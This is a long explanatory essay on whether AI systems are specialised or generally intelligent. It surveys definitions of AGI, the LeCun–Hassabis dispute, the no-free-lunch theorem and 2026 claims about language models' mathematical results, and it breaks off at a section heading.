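# Is machine intelligence specialised or general, and is the gap one of software or hardware?

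## What do "specialised", "general", "software" and "hardware" mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can handle. Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. AlphaFold, a program from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. The same model can translate a letter or find the fault in a computer program, and its makers did not have to build a separate part for each job.

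Researchers call Deep Blue and AlphaFold narrow, or specialised, because each is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about whether large language models have it or have only a very large collection of specialised skills. They also disagree about whether any shortfall comes from the models' design, the way they learn, or the machines that run them.

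How general a system is and how well it performs are separate questions. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, graded systems on performance and generality separately. They classed AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish as narrow but gave them the top grade for performance, above every human. They classed ChatGPT as general but gave it the low grade "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The boundary between narrow and general is unclear. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish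 Line?* noted that the scheme gives no number of tasks at which a system becomes general, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third category, "broad", between the two.

### Doing many tasks and learning many tasks

Someone who calls a system general may mean that it can already do many tasks, or that it can learn many tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrated the difference by imagining a change to the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. They also asked whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do very little, is less intelligent than an adult. They leaned towards judging intelligence by learning, and suggested that it is the ability to adapt as fast as the problem allows.

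The range of tasks that people have in mind varies too. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sorted the published definitions both by doing against learning and by scope. Simplified a little, their scheme gives six different claims that can all pass under the word "general":

| Scope | The system can do it | The system can learn it |
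|---|---|---|
| Anything computable | It succeeds in any situation that a computer program could generate | It works out the rules of any such situation from experience |
| Anything humans do | It matches people across the whole range of human abilities | It acquires human skills about as efficiently as a person |
| Anything of economic value | It outperforms people at most paid work | It picks up most jobs with training |

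Goldfeder and colleagues add a category, "anything important", for useful tasks that humans cannot do. They also argue that no intelligence, including human intelligence, is general over the widest scope. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) belongs in the middle row, on the side of doing, because its standard is "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

For the "doing" sense there is a simple formula. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model $M$ as

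$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is a probability distribution over tasks. In words, generality is the average score on tasks drawn from $Q$. This avoids any appeal to a hidden quantity called intelligence, but it leaves a lot to the choice of $Q$. If $Q$ contained only chess positions, Deep Blue would come out as almost perfectly general.

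The ambitions to build machines that are broad and that learn are both about as old as the field. In 1959 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on their General Problem Solver, a program that separated its search method from its facts about any one problem. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference, which in practice worked for puzzles and proofs in logic. In the 1970s and 1980s much of the effort went into expert systems, which were narrow because engineers built them by writing down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, for example for diagnosing infections. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that the field once widely expected to solve intelligence by encoding human skills as rules and human knowledge in databases, and that AI textbooks often left out learning altogether until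 the mid-1980s. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can serve wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it caught on among researchers who thought projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed the field. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a slight on everyone with more limited goals.

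### Three definitions

Legg and Hutter collected dozens of older definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number that marks how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count and changes its guess will earn more, so a good score can depend on learning even though the formula measures only results:

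$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ for its universal intelligence. $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable probabilities and never give more than 1 in total reward, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight with every extra bit, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. The formula adds up the weighted rewards over all environments in $E$. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to match Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

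Deep Blue scores badly on this scale because it earns a high reward in chess, one fairly complex environment with a small weight, but little in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten this learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it outranks Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. A large practical drawback of the measure is that nobody can calculate an agent's $\Upsilon$, only approximate it, because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Researchers still use the measure to think about intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, but then describes AGI more loosely, as roughly median human level at most cognitive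 tasks.

François Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote his paper, thought that skill was the wrong thing to measure. Developers can buy skill, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably, and it could only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. So Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for three things: the system's priors (what it started with), its experience, and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks, meaning how far the test departs from the practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge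 and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ the value the evaluator places on solving it. $C$ runs over the courses of training that bring the system up to that level, and $p(C)$ is the probability of each. $P_T$ is the share of a solution present in the system at the start, and $E_{T,C}$ is the relevant new information the system receives in training. $GD_{T,C}$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the practice problems perfectly. Chollet measured the last three quantities by lengths of shortest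 programs, so his formula, like Legg and Hutter's, is uncomputable.

If the test only repeats the practice, $GD$ is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does. Chollet also rejected a single scale for all possible minds, and tied the scope of his measure to tasks that humans do. He published the paper with a set of puzzles that became the first ARC-AGI test.

The third definition has the most money behind it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison dates the charter's first publication to April 2018. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) identifies two conditions in the definition: breadth across kinds of work, and the autonomy to do that work without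 a person directing each step. The definition doesn't address how a system acquired its skill, or whether it could learn a job that did not exist last year. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could check whether a system meets this definition, since the list of tasks keeps growing. In a later statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), keeps the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define AGI. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

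The same system can rate highly under one of these definitions and poorly under another. If a system trained on enormous amounts of data for every common office job then outperformed people at most paid work without supervision, it would be AGI under OpenAI's charter. It might score close to zero on Chollet's formula, because the work resembles its training and the experience term is huge. Legg and Hutter's table-keeping learner outranks Deep Blue on their scale but would be of no use to an employer. Morris and colleagues classed the early ChatGPT as general, yet it fell well short of the charter's standard. It also looks poor on efficiency, and the AI researcher Joscha Bach made much the same complaint about current models, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first.

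### From the chips up

An AI system consists of layers, and only the lowest, the chips, is hardware. Chips store numbers, move them and do arithmetic on them. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a system's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses in training or in operation. Ten thousand chips that each perform $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would carry out about $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in a hundred days at full speed.

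A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another. Its architecture is its design, meaning which parts it has and how they connect. Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The calculation at each token can use the tokens before it. Architecture counts as software because the same chips can run networks with very different architectures.

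A new network produces noise because its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, start out more or less random. The training method determines how they change. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, trains the network to predict the next token in a stretch of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual one more probable. For a large model, it does this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning uses the scheme of actions and rewards that Legg and Hutter borrowed for their definition. The network makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule rewards the successful ones, and the program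 adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely.

Data form a separate layer, because the same architecture and training method will produce a chess player from records of games and a translator from pairs of texts. Together these produce the model's weights, which companies normally fix before release, so a user's conversation doesn't change them. But a released model can still pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This complicates Chollet's distinction between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen record of what the system can do at one task. A language model with fixed weights looks like a skill program, but it behaves like a learning system when it masters an unfamiliar task inside a prompt.

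The outermost layer is the harness, the program that feeds a model its inputs, keeps its notes or memory, and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like environments, under a standard set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after every move. It scored 99.9% under a set-up that kept the reasoning between moves, and Business Standard stressed that the model itself had not changed. Burnell and colleagues think that testers should evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools. They concede that this is awkward, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

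A shortfall is a hardware problem if running today's programs on faster or different chips would fix it, and a software problem if running a better program on today's chips would fix it. Many shortfalls could be both, since a wasteful training method may still succeed on a big enough machine. Software and hardware also both affect speed. Burnell and colleagues note that how quickly a system solves a problem depends partly on the strategy it uses and partly on its chips and network connection.

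## Can any intelligence be general, even a human one?

Yann LeCun argues that human intelligence is not general, although people who define AGI usually have it in mind as their example. LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025. In February 2025 he told an audience in Paris that he disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. On a podcast that December, he said that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. One of his examples was chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

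Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system has an architecture that is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and he counted both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that humans had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

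LeCun's fullest answer is in the February 2026 paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues. They distinguish acting intelligently in every computable environment (the "universal" sense, from Legg and Hutter) from being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources, which is how they read Hassabis. They deny that humans can do either. They doubt that a brain is even roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, and add that even if it is, a person has finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

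Hassabis was defending a claim about what is possible, not about current systems. At Davos in January 2026, he said those systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

### Could a brain learn anything computable?

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program. A person with enough paper and patience could do the same by hand. But Hassabis's claim was about learning, and working out the right program from examples is much harder than running one that somebody else supplies.

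Taken literally, the claim is false, and the proof comes from one of Hassabis's own co-founders at DeepMind. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considered programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. Take any such predictor $p$. Now write another program that runs $p$, looks at its guess and outputs the opposite:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n)$$

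If $p$ would guess 0 at the start, the sequence starts with 1. If $p$ would guess 1 after seeing that first digit, the next digit is 0. An ordinary program can generate the sequence this way, so the sequence is computable, yet $p$ gets every digit wrong. More time, memory or data won't help, because Legg's proof already allows $p$ unlimited amounts of all three.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces the trick to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method of learning from experience. Solomonoff induction itself combines the forecasts of all computable predictors, so that the combined forecast never does worse than the best of them by more than a fixed amount. It escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it.

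Legg's other results matter more here than the fact that a sequence can be built to defeat one particular brain. He showed that for any number $n$, there is a predictor that eventually learns every sequence that a program of $n$ bits or fewer can generate. Any such predictor must itself be about $n$ bits long or longer. So a learner can have a very wide range, but only if it is complex. It may also have to be extremely slow. The predictor in Legg's proof runs all the candidate programs in parallel, and for $n = 100$ there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ of them.

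This leaves Hassabis with the weaker claim that a brain could learn anything computable up to some level of complexity. It also gives LeCun's side a good reason to say that the phrase "enough time and memory" hides most of the difficulty. It does not establish how wide a real brain's range is.

### The case for dropping the word "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans evolved to survive in the physical world and can adapt well only to tasks close to that. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player ever, yet a programmer can now write a program that plays far better without much difficulty. They conclude that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards. Many animals also beat humans at tasks outside the human range, such as echolocation. In a keynote in India that February, LeCun added route planning and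 equation solving to these examples. He said people think they are general because "we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

The Carlsen argument is a good one against treating human performance as a ceiling, but a weaker one against the generality of human intelligence. Carlsen's losses to computers show that he is less skilled than a machine at one task, and a learner can be mediocre at every task and still be able to learn a great many of them. Chess even fits poorly with the claim that human intelligence is narrow, since humans did not evolve to play it and millions learn it anyway. His losses do suggest that human skill reaches its limit early on tasks that need a lot of exact memory.

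Goldfeder and colleagues then set three conditions for a definition of the field's goal. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be internally consistent (if it uses the word "general", the thing it describes has to be general), and there must be a way to measure progress. They reject every definition in their survey. Legg and Hutter's fails on feasibility, because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. Chollet's fails on consistency, because Chollet himself wrote that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, and that fails on consistency too, since it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones such as walking. OpenAI's sentence about economically valuable work appears in their table twice. Under OpenAI's name it fails because nobody can assess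 it, and under Morris and colleagues' name it fails for inconsistency. (They do note that a definition may fail for several reasons and that they list only one.)

If "general" means "without exception", it's hard to see how any definition of general intelligence could be both feasible and consistent. A definition that covers all computable tasks is infeasible, and one that covers fewer is inconsistent because it isn't general. But people don't use the word that strictly elsewhere, since they call a hospital "general" even though it doesn't treat every disease.

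Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure progress by how quickly the system picks up new skills. They say that SAI is closest to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general and see no reason to benchmark it against people. They expect that the best way to build it is with many specialised systems, and argue that the AI that folds proteins should not be the same one that folds laundry.

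SAI has some of the problems that its authors find in other definitions. They admit that they have not defined "utility", so nobody knows which non-human tasks to include when measuring the speed of learning. The human half of the definition also covers a very wide range of tasks, arguably wider than Hassabis's, because it includes physical ones. SAI emphasises how fast a system learns, whereas many of the rejected definitions emphasise what it can already do. It also allows the learning to produce a specialist.

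### The no-free-lunch theorem

The argument that truly general intelligence is infeasible rests largely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. The theorem is, roughly, that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

To see why, suppose a learner has to discover a rule that gives a 0 or a 1 for every string of three bits. It sees the answers for six of the eight strings: 000 gives 0, 001 gives 1, 010 gives 0, 011 gives 1, 100 gives 0 and 101 gives 1. It must guess the answers for the other two, 110 and 111. Most people would notice that the answer so far has always equalled the last bit, and would guess 0 and 1. But if every possible rule was equally likely at the start, the four rules that fit the six answers are still equally likely. The table compares three learners by the number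 of correct guesses, out of two.

| True answers for 110 and 111 | Follows the pattern (guesses 0, 1) | Bets against the pattern (guesses 1, 0) | Always guesses 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner averages one right out of two, however clever its method, which is what a coin toss would achieve. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the general result as

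$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, A) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, B)$$

Here $d$ is the data the learner has seen, $A$ and $B$ are any two learning methods, and $\Phi$ is the expected error on cases outside $d$. Cases in $d$ are excluded because a method could get those right by memorising them. The equation holds when all possible rules are equally likely and the measure of error meets some common conditions.

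Chollet used the theorem the same way in a 2017 essay to conclude that there is no such thing as general intelligence. But it is a strange theorem to use in favour of specialists, because its premise rules out success in narrow learning, general learning and science alike. In the table, a learner that specialises in last-bit rules does no better than one that always guesses 0. If all possible rules relating amino-acid sequences to protein shapes were equally likely, AlphaFold would do no better than chance on a protein it had not seen.

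Wolpert himself does not think that all problems are equally likely in the real world. He calls the assumption a tool for proving other results, and the one he stresses is that performance depends on how well a method is "aligned" with the problems it meets. For a method $A$, the expected score is a weighted sum,

$$\text{expected score of } A = \sum_f P(f)\, S_A(f)$$

where $f$ runs over the possible problems, $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting each one, and $S_A(f)$ is how well $A$ does on it. With equal probabilities the sum comes out the same for every method. With unequal ones it usually doesn't, and a method that does well on the likely problems has a real advantage.

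Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the tie holds for search problems, such as finding the highest point in a landscape. If every problem in the set is equally likely, all search methods tie if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling any problem's values among its locations always gives another problem in the set. Real landscapes don't form such a set, because shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps would give a field of spikes unlike any place on Earth. Igel and Toussaint think the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

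None of this makes one learner good at everything, but it does allow some learners to be more general than others. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with coins. A very narrow rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula from probability theory, gives heads a probability of

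$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. It begins at one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it has moved to about two thirds. After a couple of hundred flips it does nearly as well as the narrow rule on the 0.73 coin, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can do better still. Given heads, tails, tails, over and over, Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip. Each learner in this series copes with a wider range of orderly environments than the one before. Solomonoff induction would come above the person, if anybody could run it.

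### Why real problems are different

The reply to Chollet assumes that the world is orderly. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how orderly real data are, and whether neural networks have a matching preference for order. They measured order by how much the data can be compressed. If a short program can reproduce a long list of answers, the answers contain a pattern for a learner to find. Almost no random lists can be compressed this way. The probability that a program can shorten a random string by $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{1-k}$, so the chance of saving 100 bits is at most about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$.

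The researchers trained small networks on tables of data from many fields and on photographs with category labels, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the tables, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than a plain list of the labels. The theorem's assumption that all rules are equally likely is therefore far from true for real data.

They also tested a convolutional network, which is designed for images and relies on neighbouring pixels being related. They gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, with each column turned into a pixel. The network performed well, even though its design should have been a handicap because columns in a table have no meaningful neighbours. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of the learned solution accounted for most of the performance.

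The same preference turned up in language models. When Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model, number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer. For example, 0, 3, 8, 15 is a simple sequence because $(2+i) \times i$ produces it. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple strings of 0s and 1s far more often than chance would.

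Wolpert warns that showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not, by itself, establish which method to use, because the method's preferences must match the distribution. In these experiments, Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence about both the distribution of problems and the learners' preferences. They conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple answers can work across many fields, and that people should stop citing the theorem as a reason why each problem needs its own specialised learner.

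In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) reach a compatible position through a more philosophical argument. They point out that the theorems assume a learning algorithm takes in only data. Many standard algorithms also take in a model, a set of assumptions about the problem, and it is fair to expect them to do as well as possible relative to that model. Such an algorithm can be generic even though each use of it involves a bias.

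The compression argument also weakens the remark about a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. There are $2^{50}$ strings of 50 bits, or about $10^{15}$, and so about $2^{10^{15}}$ yes-or-no rules over them. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has only $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits to set, so it can represent at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ rules, an infinitesimal fraction of the total. But nearly all the missing rules are patternless lists of answers. No mind or machine could learn one of these from examples; it would have to store the whole list. Failing at them therefore doesn't make humans specialised in any interesting sense, though failing at problems with a pattern that some other learner could find would.

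Such problems certainly exist, and here LeCun's side has the stronger argument. A short program can encrypt a message so well that nobody without the key can tell the output from noise, so a simple origin doesn't guarantee that a learner with limited time can find the pattern. Goldblum and colleagues themselves say that transformers are limited because they do a bounded amount of computation on each input, and they cite work in which transformers failed at simple problems with a recursive structure. They also say that a transformer that writes out its reasoning is still not Turing complete, because it can only take in a finite amount of text. That is a problem for Hassabis's comparison unless "approximate" is read very loosely. Their datasets are also ones that people thought worth collecting, so they may be tidier, or more suited to human interests, than the full range of learnable problems.

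### Words and facts

LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither thinks that a finite system can be good at everything, and both treat the ability to learn as central. In February 2026 LeCun called adaptability the hallmark of true intelligence. In May he said that intelligence shows when you solve new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Hassabis's example of hunter-gatherer brains designing airliners illustrates that kind of adaptability. The two men use "general" differently. LeCun means unlimited, while Hassabis mostly means very wide in range, so they can both be right when LeCun says that no intelligence is general and Hassabis says that brains are extremely general. Hassabis made the confusion worse by appealing to Turing machines, which suggests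 the unlimited generality that Legg's proof rules out.

There is also a factual disagreement about how much a human or a machine can learn with the memory, time and examples it actually has. The reply to Chollet points out that people can function on the Moon, drive cars and fly aeroplanes, none of which their ancestors did. Chollet had asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use its eight limbs. The reply grants that the part of the brain that controls movement might be too specialised for this, but says people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate practice. Much depends on whether tools count. A person with a computer, which is itself a human invention, has the memory for chess that LeCun says the brain lacks, but a person without one will probably never calculate 20 moves ahead along thousands of branches, however long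 they train.

Goldfeder and colleagues predict more specifically that, with limited resources, a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will do worse than a specialist at each. They argue that tasks can compete for space inside a network, and that some planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so an agent can avoid a lot of work by restricting the situations it has to handle. They also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That last argument assumes that the tasks have to be learned separately, but a learner that finds structure common to many tasks has to learn that structure only once. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share structure.

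They also say a broad system might match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each task to a dedicated part of itself. This exception makes the prediction harder to test, because such a system would look like a generalist from outside. Choosing the right part need not be very hard. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if a program chose among 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples, the chosen model's measured error would, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. A fair test of the prediction would therefore have to fix the total data and compute in advance, and count everything inside the broad system towards those totals.

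## What are the arguments that today's models are general, and that they are narrow?

LeCun and Hassabis were mostly arguing about what a mind could do in principle. But in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February, four researchers, two of them philosophers, argued that current large language models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

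Others had made similar claims in 2023. A group at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that people would one day recognise the models of the time as the first true AGI, much as they now recognise the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. But the Nature article addresses the usual objections one by one, and it drew replies from philosophers and AI researchers, two of them in Nature.

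### From behaviour to intelligence

The argument starts from a common working definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they work from clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. They accept that one could coherently say even humans lack general intelligence, but set that view aside as too far from most discussion of AI.

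They then use the human case to rule out requirements that no person could meet. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they reject perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design and abilities beyond the human range as requirements. They still require breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them.

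Chen and colleagues next argue from behaviour. People infer that a colleague understands something from conversation and from how the colleague solves problems, because understanding is the best explanation of what they see. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, by evidence that accumulates in three tiers. According to Johnson, the first is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the same university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman and requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached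 the first two tiers, and that nobody requires a person to reach the third.

They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, then so do current models. A critic can argue that the models don't really have the breadth, or that behaviour is evidence of general intelligence in people but not in machines. Most of the replies make one of these two arguments.

### Mathematics and the third tier

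By the end of November 2026, models had reached the third tier in at least one field, mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counted it as the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

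The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the seven. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of prime numbers with the points at which the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. In August Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove this. It did raise the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but the hypothesis requires all of them to.

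On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had a full proof. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check each logical step. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed that the code states the right hypothesis and proves it.

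Alpöge did much of the work. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a very skilled jockey on a very fast horse, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

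These results are much stronger evidence of depth than of general intelligence. Deep Blue was also superhuman, but only at chess. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that excellent performance on one type of task never justifies assuming broad ability beyond it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard define generality as an average score over tasks. If the average covers a thousand equally likely kinds of task, going from total failure to perfection at one of them adds 0.001 to the score. The results cover several branches of mathematics, but nothing outside it.

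Mathematics is also unusually well suited to systems that learn or work by trial and error. A model can produce thousands of flawed arguments, and Lean will reject them all and accept the one that works. Few jobs have a check like that. According to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks the methods should carry over to anything "you can definitely test", in which he includes improving AI itself. That would cover a wide range of tasks but leave out a lot of ordinary life. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

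Language models also translate, write programs and answer questions about law, which is better evidence of breadth. Deep Blue had no comparable range of abilities. In February, as now, the case for generality rested mainly on the second tier because it covers several fields.

### No body and no goals

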